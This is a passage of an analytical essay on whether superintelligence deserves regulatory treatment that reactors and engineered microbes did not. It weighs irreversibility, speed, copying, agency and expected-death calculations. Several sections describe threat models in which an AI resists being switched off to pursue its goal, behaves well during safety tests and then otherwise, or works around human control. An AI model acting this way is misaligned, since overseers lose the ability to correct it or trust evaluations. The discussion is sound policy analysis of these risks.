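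Critics can also use scope to argue against regulation. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk, because "if no one builds it, everyone dies". It says that AI progress depends on investment and on Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, and that a pause would scare off investors and the momentum would be hard to recover. This is a serious argument against a permanent ban, at least for anyone who thinks superintelligence could cure ageing. It is weaker against a pause, because better chips would keep making AI cheaper to build even if the investors left. Many people alive today might miss the benefits, but their grandchildren could still have them, which would be impossible after an extinction.

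### No second attempt

Yudkowsky has long argued that engineers must get the aims of a dangerously capable AI right on the first critical try, since a failure would leave nobody to learn from it. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a related point in his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin thinks that many islands of civilisation would survive even a nuclear war, an artificial pandemic or the worst climate change, and could rebuild, but that a superintelligent AI that turned against us might leave none.

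Nuclear reactors can be made safer after an accident. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around the cables. The fire disabled many of one reactor's safety systems. Nobody died, and the regulator later wrote much stricter fire rules. Most engineering improves in this way, which requires that people survive the accidents to learn from them.

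This reason is narrower than irreversibility, though the two are easily confused. People often do irreversible things, and a society can recover from an act it can't undo as long as the society survives. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected to engineered bacteria in the 1970s because nobody can recall a new form of life. He was right that nobody can, but the same objection would rule out too many other things. Australian officials released cane toads in 1935 to eat the beetles in the sugar cane, and the country still can't get rid of them. The toads have been a disaster for native wildlife, but Australians learned from the mistake and became much stricter about imported animals.

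One reply is that companies release many weaker AI models first, so engineers get plenty of attempts before the one that matters. This helps a lot if what they learn also applies to stronger models. Yudkowsky doubts that it does, since a weaker system may behave well because it can't escape human control. Whether he is right depends on whether AI systems have aims worth hiding, which nobody can determine from the number of releases.

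### An immature science

Yudkowsky and Soares think the gamble is doubly bad because the field is "woefully immature". Engineers build a language model by adjusting billions of numbers until it does well on many examples, rather than by writing out its behaviour line by line. Nobody can reliably tell from the numbers what the model will do in a new situation. Developers mostly find out what a model can do by testing it afterwards, and users sometimes discover abilities that the tests missed.

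If this only means that experts are uncertain, it would also have been a reason to condemn nuclear reactors and engineered bacteria in 1975. Experts disagreed about how likely a reactor was to melt down and how many cancers a small dose of radiation causes. They knew even less about engineered bacteria, which had existed for about two years.

The objection that developers can't predict what their own product will do applies more narrowly. It doesn't apply much to reactors, because a designer could calculate how much power the core would produce and what would happen when an operator lowered the control rods. It applies somewhat to engineered microbes. A biologist who gave a bacterium the gene for a known protein had a good idea what it would make, but was less sure how it would fare outside the laboratory. That uncertainty would have supported a short pause while biologists learned more.

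Immaturity alone is a poor reason to stop a technology, but it matters when the stakes are too high for trial and error. The Wright brothers flew in 1903 with a thin theory of flight, and their ignorance mostly endangered themselves and a few passengers. Hanson's reply that people learn about AI by using it is a good one where failures are this small. Unlike scope, immaturity also provides a condition for lifting the restriction. If researchers could show in advance what a powerful system would try to do, an advocate of regulation would have much less reason to hold it back.

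### Speed

Buterin worries that once AI systems start improving AI systems, the strongest may pull ahead very quickly. He sees no force that could restore the balance once AIs are more powerful than humans. The statistician I. J. Good described such a loop of self-improvement in 1965.

Whether the loop would run away depends on how hard each improvement is compared with the last. Suppose the first doubling of an AI's ability takes 12 months, and each later doubling takes 70 percent as long as the one before. The total time then has a limit:

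12 + 8.4 + 5.88 + … = 12 / (1 − 0.7) = 40 months

If AI's ability doubles in 12 months and each later doubling takes 30 percent less time than the one before, ability on paper becomes infinite within 40 months. In practice something such as a chip shortage would intervene, but a great deal might happen first. If each doubling instead takes 30 percent longer than the last, progress slows and there is no explosion. Nobody has measured how doubling times change well enough to show which case is right. The AI Futures Project rejects strict "speed limits" on AI progress, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect the need for real-world feedback to slow it.

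If speed alone were enough to condemn a technology, it would have condemned nuclear reactors in 1975. In a chain reaction, each generation of neutrons produces the next, and in an ordinary reactor a generation can last about a ten-thousandth of a second. If every generation were 0.1 percent larger than the one before, power would rise about 22,000-fold in a second. Operators can control the reactor because a small share of the neutrons, under 1 percent, come out several seconds late. These late neutrons stretch the average generation to about a tenth of a second, so the same 0.1 percent growth raises power by only about 1 percent in a second.

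Physicists knew before they built the first reactor in 1942 that delayed neutrons would keep the chain reaction slow enough to control, so they could run a process that was capable of exploding. AI researchers have no comparable knowledge about AI. Speed is a good reason to treat AI differently only when researchers also lack that knowledge.

### Cheap copies

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks that AI differs from human intelligence partly in how it shares knowledge. In an interview quoted by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, he points out that people can't just send what they've learned to someone else. It takes about 20 years to bring up and train a single engineer. A trained AI model is a file, so its owner can run thousands of copies, and engineers can give what one copy has learned to the rest.

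Engineered microbes copy themselves even more easily than AI models do. A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes has about a billion descendants after ten hours. It needs only warmth and sugar, while AI models need chips and electricity, which a government can measure. Anyone who objected in 1975 to every technology that copies itself easily would have had to oppose the engineered bacteria that now make human insulin.

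Copying can also spread repairs, as software updates do. Because copying makes a harmless system more useful but a dangerous one harder to stop, an advocate has to say first which kind she means.

### A new kind of mind

Buterin's main claim is that AI is a new type of mind, one that is gaining intelligence fast and has a serious chance of overtaking humans as the planet's dominant species. People who call it "just another technology", he writes, class it with telephones, aeroplanes, contraception, guns, the printing press and the wheel. He agrees that the pessimists about those technologies were wrong, but he thinks AI is different. He lists only a few comparable events: humans surpassing monkeys, multicellular life surpassing single cells, the origin of life, and perhaps the Industrial Revolution, when machines surpassed humans in physical strength.

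Buterin isn't hostile to technology. In the same essay, he calls the US Food and Drug Administration far too conservative about approving drugs, and says he writes about slowing anything down "with a heavy heart".

Buterin's argument depends on the claim that AI might be a mind, with aims that it acts on. It doesn't depend on AI being new, or at least it shouldn't, because every invention was new once, including bacteria with toad genes in the 1970s. Buterin uses an idea that AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence, which is that very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate steps. Stuart Russell's example is a robot whose job is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent this, even though it has no fear of death. A superintelligence with almost any goal would have similar reasons to protect itself and acquire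 resources, which could bring it into conflict with humans, who use a lot of resources and might want to switch it off.

One argument for treating AI as an exception is that it might anticipate people's attempts to control it and work around them. A melting reactor core can do terrible damage, but it can't work out what the engineers will try next. Bacteria are a harder case for this argument because they evolve resistance to drugs. But they do so blindly, as large numbers die and resistant variants survive, and they can't study a containment plan or persuade a technician to open the door.

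A capable adversary makes safety testing much harder. A car behaves in a crash test as it would on the road, but an AI that recognised a test could behave well until the test was over. More generally, engineers can make an accident very unlikely by adding barriers against a hazard, but an adversary can search for gaps between them. For this reason, the AI Futures Project doesn't think that controlling a misaligned AI is enough.

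The physicist Michael Nielsen was sympathetic but thought that Buterin had claimed too much. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) observed that chess computers are vastly better than humans at a very competitive game, yet humans still run chess and no computer has taken over the world championship. This is a good argument against the idea that ability alone brings control. But a chess program has no aims beyond picking moves, and tournament organisers can exclude it, while nobody can exclude a rival company or army that lets its AI make the decisions. The example supports the view that danger comes from ability together with agency.

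Nielsen also remarks that people already live under forces much larger than themselves. In his view, someone who builds superintelligence because they think China will otherwise do it first has already surrendered a lot of agency to something superhuman. States and companies outlast and outmanoeuvre individuals, so perhaps we have some experience with powerful non-human agents, but states and companies are made of people. Buterin points out that soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and that a dictator with robot soldiers no longer has to worry about this.

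### Whether agency is a choice

If agency is the problem, engineers could build AI without it. In his follow-up, *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) again urges developers to build AI tools instead of highly autonomous agents. He compares these tools to "mecha suits for the human mind", after the giant powered armour in Japanese cartoons. As a later step, he proposes connecting people to computers more and more closely, until superintelligence is a combination of humans and machines.

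This objection weakens the claim that advanced AI must be an adversary. It doesn't remove the reason for regulation, because somebody still has to choose the safer design, and the incentives favour the dangerous one. A firm saves more money with a system that runs a project by itself than with one that asks for approval at every step. Buterin concedes that, under competition, civilisations in which humans play a lesser role would outperform those that insist on human control. Speed limits also regulate something drivers can choose. The objection does show that a rule could restrict AI's autonomy without restricting much of its intelligence.

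Critics also object that these features belong to an imaginary machine. Superintelligence doesn't exist, so an advocate can give it whatever ability her argument requires. She can answer any obstacle by saying that a superintelligence would be clever enough to get around it, and dismiss the good behaviour of present systems by saying they are too weak to count. Supporters of the argument should worry that no observation could be evidence against it.

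The objection is right about some versions of the argument. But regulators often have to consider things that nobody has built. In 1975, biologists sensibly discussed how to avoid making a bacterium that spread cancer, though none existed. A better response is for advocates to say what evidence would change their level of concern. They could agree, for example, to worry less if AI systems kept accepting correction as they became more capable, even when they could have gained by resisting it, and to worry more if they didn't. Incidents involving AI agents already provide some relevant evidence.

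### Successors instead of rivals

Some people accept that AIs may replace humans but deny that this would be a catastrophe. Hanson calls AIs our descendants. The forum essay *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares humanity to a tribe of hunter-gatherers at the beginning of agriculture. Farming brought wars, slavery and the end of whole cultures, so the tribe's world ended, but a larger world went on, and most of us are glad it did. The essay argues that the world is also larger than the human species, and that most future friendships and discoveries will probably take place among digital minds. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett calls the preference for "human values" over "AI values" largely arbitrary from an impartial moral point of view.

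An impartial person has to count AIs if they have experiences, and it would be odd to dismiss a mind because it runs on silicon. But nobody knows yet whether AIs will have experiences. If they don't, a world of machines would contain no friendships, even if their behaviour looked like friendship from outside.

Impartiality also doesn't make the victims unimportant. The hunter-gatherers had every reason to resist the people who killed them, even if we are glad to have agriculture. The same argument could excuse nearly any conquest whose winners went on to flourish. The essay doesn't go that far. It predicts peaceful coexistence, welcomes efforts to make it more likely, and says that it would be a terrible tragedy if AIs turned violent. Someone could agree with all of this and still want strong rules against building an AI that might kill people.

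### How the reasons compare

The table applies the reasons to four technologies. The entries for superintelligence describe a system that nobody has managed to align, and they are only as reliable as the arguments for them.

| Reason | Nuclear reactors | Engineered crops | Engineered pathogens | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Yes, at first | Yes, at first | Yes | Yes |
| Experts disagree about the risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
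| Endangers people who never consented | Yes | Perhaps slightly | Yes | Yes |
| Irreversible | Partly, through fallout and waste | Often, if the genes spread | Yes, after a release | Probably |
| Could kill everyone | No | No | Conceivably, but some would probably survive | Yes |
| No second attempt after the worst failure | No | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Makers can't predict what it will do | Only in rare accidents | To a small extent | In part | Yes, with present methods |
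| Can outrun human control | Yes, but physicists know how to prevent it | No | Yes, in an epidemic | Yes, if AI improves AI fast enough |
| Cheap to copy | No | Yes, by seed | Yes | Yes, given enough chips |
| Plans around attempts to correct it | No | No | No, though it evolves | Yes, if it is an agent |

The upper rows barely distinguish the technologies. An advocate who argues only that AI is new, that experts are worried and that its development cannot be reversed would, by the same reasoning, have had to oppose engineered bacteria and probably reactors too. Superintelligence clearly differs from all the other technologies only in the last row, though it comes close in the rows about extinction and second attempts.

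Engineered pathogens resemble superintelligence more than the other two do, and governments have long treated them as an exception. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling germs as weapons, came into force in March 1975. Anyone who accepted that treaty and also wanted more nuclear reactors was already making exceptions for unusually dangerous technologies.

*Biorisk is an unhelpful analogy for AI risk* notes that a pathogen can attack only human bodies, whereas an AI might attack computers, infrastructure, or social and economic systems. The post also notes that laboratories have established protocols for handling dangerous germs, and that AI had no equivalent. This last difference may reflect the age of the two fields more than how dangerous they are.

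### Superintelligence and ordinary AI

Most AI has none of the features that make superintelligence an exception. A program that checks X-rays for tumours may miss some, but a hospital that discovers this can go back to the old program or to a radiologist. The program also has no aims beyond analysing the image. The same is true of spam filters, translation software and the systems that predict how proteins fold. "AI" covers a wide range of products, and we can infer little about the others from the fact that one possible kind could kill everyone.

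This is awkward for advocates of broad AI rules. A bill might, for example, require every employer to file an impact assessment before using software to sort job applications. There may be good reasons for it, such as preventing discrimination, but the risk of extinction isn't one of them. An advocate has to weigh the bill's benefits against its drawbacks, as she would with a planning rule. It is fair to call her inconsistent if she complains that environmental reviews stop people from building flats but supports similar paperwork for employers because "AI is different".

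Arkoudas has the better approach to rules of this kind in *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code*, where he argues that regulation should start from a problem and not from a technology. The law forbids stabbing people but lets shops sell knives, and a single "FDA for algorithms" would be completely impractical. But his rule allows some controls on production, and superintelligence, like enriched uranium, would be a case for them. It poses a specific problem, a system that people can't correct, and regulation should address that problem before anyone builds one.

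A narrow exception also answers part of an objection about growth. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* predicts that "pro-technology except for AI" will sound less credible as AI comes to drive most innovation, and likens a pause today to pausing electricity in 1880. One reader replied that even if basic AI intelligence stopped improving at 2027 levels, he expected growth above 5 percent a year, mainly from robots. His opponent doubted this because most pause proposals would limit the supply of chips, which robot makers also need for training. I think stopping superintelligence would leave a lot of useful AI in place, but the methods people propose for stopping it would also restrict some of that useful AI.

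No one knows how to write a law that applies only to superintelligence. A rule has to apply before the dangerous system exists, so it needs a measurable stand-in for danger, and it will also cover some harmless systems. SB 1047 used training cost, covering models that cost over $100 million to train. Buterin rejected the common complaint that this threatened open-source AI, because the threshold was so high, but he came to think the bill was too closely tied to the technology of its day. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, soon trained a very good model for about $6 million, and with newer models, costs were shifting from training to use.

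He would begin with legal liability, especially for users, to encourage companies to build tools that do what their owners intend. If that weren't enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would stop working unless they received signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them unconnected with any military. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so a government couldn't quietly exempt its own army. The scheme wouldn't cover consumer devices.

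Until somebody used the switch, ordinary AI would go on almost as before, which is a large advantage over a pause now. But using it would also shut down most of the tumour detection and translation that runs in data centres. Stopping a superintelligence would justify that, but doing it because of a false alarm would be a terrible mistake. Buterin also doesn't expect the switch to work for long, because he thinks a laptop will be able to do what a supercomputer can do about five years after the supercomputer does it. He wants to use the extra time to build defences, which he calls defensive acceleration.

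In his later statements, Vitalik Buterin still holds that AI needs steering. Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that in February 2026 he asked for a "positive direction" in place of "undifferentiated acceleration". That spring he debated the subject with Guillaume Verdon, the founder of Extropic, in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). He also distrusts safety-minded monopolies. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* reports that he criticised a plan in which safety-minded companies would take the lead in a closed race and then push for a worldwide halt. He prefers wider defences and more access to open-weight models.

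These aims are in tension. Open models keep a few companies from controlling everyone else, but they are also easy to copy. If a model turned out to be dangerous after a million people had downloaded it, nobody could take it back. An advocate who accepts the exception for superintelligence can consistently support open release for weaker models, but she needs to say how capable a model would have to be before she opposed releasing it openly.

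## The case for one rule applied to every technology

An advocate of AI regulation can hold every technology to one rule about how bad its worst outcome could be and how likely that is, and then argue that nuclear reactors pass and superintelligence fails. Several writers proposed rules like this decades ago, before anyone was training large language models, and they had other technologies in mind as well. That gives us less reason to suspect her of choosing the rule for the answer it gives.

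### Sorting technologies by their worst outcomes

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, proposed self-replication as the dividing line in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (Wired, April 2000). He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and intelligent robots. A nuclear bomb explodes once, and making one takes rare materials and large factories that other governments can spot. An engineered germ or microscopic robot could copy itself, and a small group might create the first one with knowledge and ordinary equipment. Joy concluded that scientists should give up the most dangerous research, as the United States had given up biological weapons.

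Joy distinguishes dangerous technologies from safe ones by whether they can copy themselves. Reactors count as safe because a reactor can't build another reactor. But baker's yeast counts as dangerous, and so do the bacteria that make insulin, which any objection to easy copying would also rule out. Joy's point about access is stronger. If a few people with cheap equipment can do enormous damage, a government can't protect anyone by watching the large factories.

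In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, a rule about the order in which technologies arrive (discussed in Nielsen 2024, *Notes on Differential Technological Development*). Bostrom doubted that governments could prevent a technology with large commercial potential, at least if it needed no rare materials or big plants. An imperfect ban is good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, because a little cheating does little harm, but with self-replicating robots a single breach could be fatal. He therefore wanted to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. For example, vaccines and sensors for germs should come before new biological weapons.

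Nielsen thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too easily. An imperfect ban can still be useful, just as a lock is worth having even though it won't keep out a determined burglar. Opponents of nuclear power didn't stop it altogether, but they plausibly raised its cost enough to stop or delay some kinds of reactor.

Bostrom himself used the rule in 2002 to argue for getting superintelligence early. He thought that people would have to face its dangers sooner or later, and that it would help them with other dangers, such as hostile nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would call work on superintelligence protective. The rule hasn't changed, but people now apply it with different forecasts. This history shows that the rule wasn't made up to condemn AI, and that an advocate can't condemn AI with the rule alone.

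*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back once it is drawn. Nobody has drawn a black one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck. His main example is an imaginary history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments would have to ban physics or confiscate glass, and he expects many cities would still be destroyed.

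Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition:

- states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law;
- no reliable mechanism solves global problems in which vital national interests are at stake;
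- people have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He doesn't claim that the urn contains a black ball, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't.

By this definition, a reactor is nowhere near a black ball, but a tool that let any biology student start a pandemic would be one. An advocate who accepts the hypothesis can put superintelligence in the same category as that tool. But Bostrom says that protecting against every invention of this type would require real-time surveillance of the whole world, and that in some cases governments would need it before the invention arrived. James Broughel, an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute,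 objects that a global totalitarian regime would itself be an existential threat, though his report *Rules for Robots* allows that extreme measures can sometimes make sense. Bostrom also describes narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored firms make DNA to order so that nobody else needs a machine for it.

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) asks whether anyone will discover a "recipe for ruin", a simple and cheap procedure that would let a small group of people with an ordinary education do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen expects that scientists will eventually find some if research continues under present institutions, and that superintelligence would make this happen sooner. Without superintelligence, he would probably leave the problem to later generations, because people have coped surprisingly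 well with the dangers of technology so far.

He cares less about whether an AI obeys its owner than about how much power it gives that owner. A perfectly obedient superintelligence could do terrible damage if it obeyed Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Someone who reasons this way can treat AI as the most urgent case under a general rule without deciding whether it is a new kind of mind.

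### Building defences first

Buterin's "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, is a version of differential technological development for people who distrust central authority. He asks whether a technology makes it easier to attack or easier to defend. His model is Switzerland, which is hard to invade and has kept an unusually free and decentralised government. He wants more technologies, including vaccines, cleaner indoor air and encryption, that make defence easier, as the mountains did for the Swiss. In passages that Nielsen quotes, Buterin says the idea would apply well even if fears about AI proved largely unfounded. It also avoids concentrating power, which he distrusts and which Bostrom's worldwide surveillance would almost certainly require.

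Companies that care only about profit won't build enough of these defences. A school that filters its air protects hundreds of families who never pay for it. Nielsen considers it a key problem that Buterin doesn't really say how markets would have to change.

It is also difficult to tell defence from offence. Nielsen gives several examples on which well-informed people disagree:

- Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield looks purely defensive, but many analysts thought it would make the United States more willing to strike first.
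- Computers connected to the brain might help people keep up with AI, or might let companies and governments control them.
- Bostrom gave some kinds of geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) as examples of dangerous technology, while others see them as protection against global warming.
- A vaccine protects people, but an attacker could use one to protect his own side before releasing a germ.

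The mathematician John von Neumann wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate.

Nielsen grants that the distinction is often clear for present technologies, such as flame-resistant building materials. It is much harder to draw for the long-run effects of new technologies, which Bostrom introduced the rule to address. So an advocate can say with some confidence that a new reactor won't threaten civilisation and that a superintelligence might. She can say much less about an AI that finds flaws in software, because it helps whoever gets to the flaw first.

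### Stricter rules for catastrophes

The philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a much stricter rule in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979. Because modern technology lets people harm future generations, he wanted everyone to act in ways compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". When so much is at stake, he would give bad forecasts more weight than good ones. He thought people may gamble with what belongs to them, but may risk humanity's existence only to avert a supreme evil, not to make life better.

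Someone who follows Jonas can approve of reactors, since no reactor puts humanity's existence at risk, and reject superintelligence however large its benefits. But he set no clear minimum probability for such a risk, so a far-fetched story about extinction might be enough to stop almost anything. His exception for averting a supreme evil could also be used to justify building superintelligence, by someone who thinks it a supreme evil that everyone now alive will die of age or disease.

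The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks that broad precaution contradicts itself. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he argued that every option carries risks. A new drug may kill some patients, but banning it may kill others it would have cured, so a rule against risking lives forbids both the drug and the ban. Broughel agrees and gives the example of golden rice, which scientists engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency and which regulation delayed by up to ten years, by some estimates.

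Sunstein kept a narrower rule for catastrophes. When nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes and the worst would be catastrophic, a government may sensibly choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which economists call maximin. He added that the precaution mustn't cost too much or create a comparable danger. People have used similar rules outside AI. Nassim Taleb and his co-authors argued against genetically engineered crops because of the risk of ruin, and a group of biologists warned in 2024 against making mirror bacteria.

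Broughel also accepts strict controls in some cases, but only where a harm is fairly likely as well as devastating and irreversible. For superintelligence, the choice between his rule and Sunstein's may decide whether strict controls are justified. Experts' estimates of the risk of extinction run from almost nothing to near certainty, so an advocate of controls will have trouble showing that the harm is likely, as Broughel's rule requires. Under Sunstein's rule, the same disagreement is a reason to take precautions that don't sacrifice too much. Mandatory safety tests surely meet that condition, but a halt lasting decades might not if AI would have saved many millions of lives in the meantime.

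Broughel would make resilience the default, meaning reliance on markets and growing wealth to cope with whatever goes wrong. He considers eight AGI scenarios and finds resilience the best choice in four and prevention clearly the best in none. The count gives little support for that default, because the scenarios aren't equally likely or equally bad. A homeowner who listed eight ways the year could go, only one of which included a fire, might still want insurance.

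### A reactor and an AI under the same rule

People can agree on a general rule and still disagree about every case, so it helps to put numbers into one. Suppose the rule is this:

*Restrict a technology if the restriction would avoid more expected deaths than it would cause.*

Broughel recommends this kind of comparison, called risk-risk analysis. The rule leaves out money, injuries and future generations, but it applies to a reactor and an AI in the same way.

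A reactor with a capacity of one gigawatt, running a little over 90 percent of the time, makes about 8 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year. Our World in Data, a research website based in Oxford, puts the deaths from coal power at about 24.6 per TWh, nearly all from air pollution. If the reactor replaces coal, it saves

8 × 24.6 ≈ 197 lives a year

Now assume that a severe accident would kill 10,000 people. To cancel the gain, its probability would have to reach

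197 / 10,000 ≈ 2 percent a year

Commercial reactors have run for a combined total of roughly 20,000 years. A severe accident rate of 2 percent per reactor per year would have meant about 400 accidents. Two accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, released large amounts of radioactive material, which is a rate of about 0.01 percent. Counting each of the five reactors that melted down in those two accidents and at Three Mile Island gives 0.025 percent. Both rates are far below 2 percent, so reactors pass easily.

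The result depends on what the reactor replaces. Gas causes about 2.8 deaths per TWh according to the same source, which lowers the break-even probability to about 0.2 percent, and the reactor still passes. Wind causes about 0.04 deaths per TWh, which lowers the break-even probability to about 0.003 percent. The reactor then fails under the harsh assumption of 10,000 deaths per accident, but only by a death or two a year, which other considerations could easily outweigh.

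For AI, assume that a year's delay means forgoing 6 million lives that AI would have saved, and that extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive. The delay pays if it reduces the probability of extinction by more than

6 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.07 percentage points

The figure of 6 million is a guess. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) reports that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, so AI would have to prevent roughly one death in ten. No present system comes close to preventing that many. If AI prevented every death, the break-even would rise to about 0.76 percentage points.

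It matters even more whether a delay would reduce the risk at all. If it wouldn't, 6 million people would die for no benefit, and under this rule nobody should delay, even if the chance of extinction is 50 percent. Suppose the chance is 10 percent and a year of safety research removes a hundredth of it. That lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is just about enough to justify the delay. If the chance is only 1 percent, the same research lowers it by 0.01 points, which isn't enough.

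| Case | Assumption | Restriction pays if |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor replacing coal | 197 lives saved a year | the chance of an accident that kills 10,000 exceeds about 2% a year |
| Reactor replacing gas | 22 lives saved a year | that chance exceeds about 0.2% a year |
| Reactor replacing wind | 0.3 lives saved a year | that chance exceeds about 0.003% a year |
| One-year AI delay | 6 million lives forgone | it cuts extinction risk by over 0.07 points |
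| One-year AI delay | 62 million lives forgone | it cuts extinction risk by over 0.76 points |
| One-year AI delay that cuts no risk | any number of lives forgone | never |

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could fail to reduce the risk or could increase it. Development might move to less scrupulous companies or to secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance suddenly when the pause ended. People might also pause too early, see no benefit, and refuse to pause again when it would have helped. None of these is certain, but anyone advocating a delay has to argue both that AI is dangerous and that a delay would work.

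The figures would change if the rule counted years of life instead of lives. The average person would lose about 40 years to extinction, while most people who die of disease are old and have fewer years to lose. This makes the case for a delay stronger, though it would be weaker if AI also made the people it saved live much longer, as Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could.

The comparison supports favouring reactors over coal and being far more careful with superintelligence, but the evidence for the first conclusion is much better. Researchers can estimate coal deaths from actual pollution and count reactor accidents. Nobody has measured how many lives AI will save, the chance that it will kill everyone, or the effect of a delay.

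### What drives the economic models

Economists have built more careful versions of the same comparison, and their answers differ a great deal because their assumptions do.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology study a technology that speeds up growth in every industry that adopts it but may turn out to be harmful. Some industries won't be able to give it up if it does, and society learns over time whether the harm is coming, so the best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and faster as time passes without a disaster. When the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should even be adopted more slowly, because there is more to lose.

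This result depends on irreversibility, because there would be much less reason to wait if every industry could easily switch back. It also depends on the basic model's assumption that people learn simply as time passes. If people learn about AI mainly by using it, as Hanson and others think, slow adoption also slows the learning.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) how long a society should run an AI that makes it richer but might kill everyone in any given year. In his simplest model it should continue as long as

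*g* / *δ* > *v*

Here *g* is the growth rate that AI brings, *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction, and *v* is the value people put on a year of life, as a multiple of their yearly consumption. Jones takes *v* to be about 6 in the United States today. With growth of 10 percent a year and a risk of 1 percent, *g*/*δ* is 10, which is more than *v*, so it makes sense to start. At that growth rate, it doesn't make sense to start if the yearly risk is above about 1.7 percent.

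As people get richer, an extra dollar means less to them and staying alive means more, so *v* rises until they should stop. How fast it rises depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them. If every doubling of income is worth the same to them, they should run the AI for 40 years, which would make them about 55 times richer but carry a one in three chance of extinction. With the same AI and the same danger, but each doubling worth only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, about 57 percent richer and with a cumulative extinction risk of about 4 percent.

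People would accept a higher risk of extinction from AI if it also lengthened their lives, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra money does. In a version of his model where AI also halves the death rate, Jones finds that even people for whom extra money soon loses its value would accept a one-off extinction risk of about 25% or more.

Matt Clancy, an economist who works on science policy, applied a similar method to science as a whole in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). He weighed the gains in health and income from science against the danger that advances in biology will make engineered pandemics more frequent and more deadly. He found that the returns to science are strongly positive if one leaves aside the chance that a pandemic ends civilisation. If that chance is included, the answer depends on how much one values the long-run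 future and on whose forecasts one believes. Clancy took his forecasts from a tournament in which subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, gave very different probabilities of extinction.

Clancy's result is useful here because he does the same calculation for all of science rather than for AI or any other single technology. He still has to account for the risk of extinction, and a small disagreement about its probability can reverse the conclusion.

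Bostrom's 2026 paper is the most favourable to building superintelligence. He counts only people who are alive now, and compares them to a patient who must decide on risky surgery for a fatal disease. Without superintelligence, he gives the average person 40 more years. With it, he assumes that medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching at once and never launching, the launch raises life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction, *x*, satisfies

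(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This allows a risk of up to 97 percent. The cut-off is that high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year life expectancy. If a successful launch raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the cut-off would fall to 33 percent.

Waiting for safer AI is usually better than either of these options. In the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, it is best to wait about eight months. If it starts at 50 percent, it is best to wait about nine years. If waiting brings no progress on safety, it is best to launch immediately at a risk of 80 or even 95 percent, and never to launch at 99 percent. Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3 percent, which makes distant years of life count for less than near ones. At that rate, with no safety progress, it is best never to launch at a risk of 50 percent, because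 most of the 1,400 years are too far away to count for much.

The model makes short delays look deadlier than they are. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate that gives people an average of 40 more years, which means 2.5 percent of them, or about 200 million people, die every year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.76 percent a year. Over a delay of a few years, the model therefore overestimates deaths by a factor of roughly three, though the error shrinks over several decades as today's population ages.

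Bostrom suggests moving quickly to AGI and then perhaps pausing for a few months or years before deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the actual system to study. The plan depends on the people in charge being able to stop at that point, and on the system being safe enough to study. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

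The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is much harsher about the paper. In *Full speed ahead*, he reads it as mostly in favour of rushing, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom argues that older people have more reason than the young to want an early launch, since they can't wait as long, but Häggström, who is 58, is worried that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

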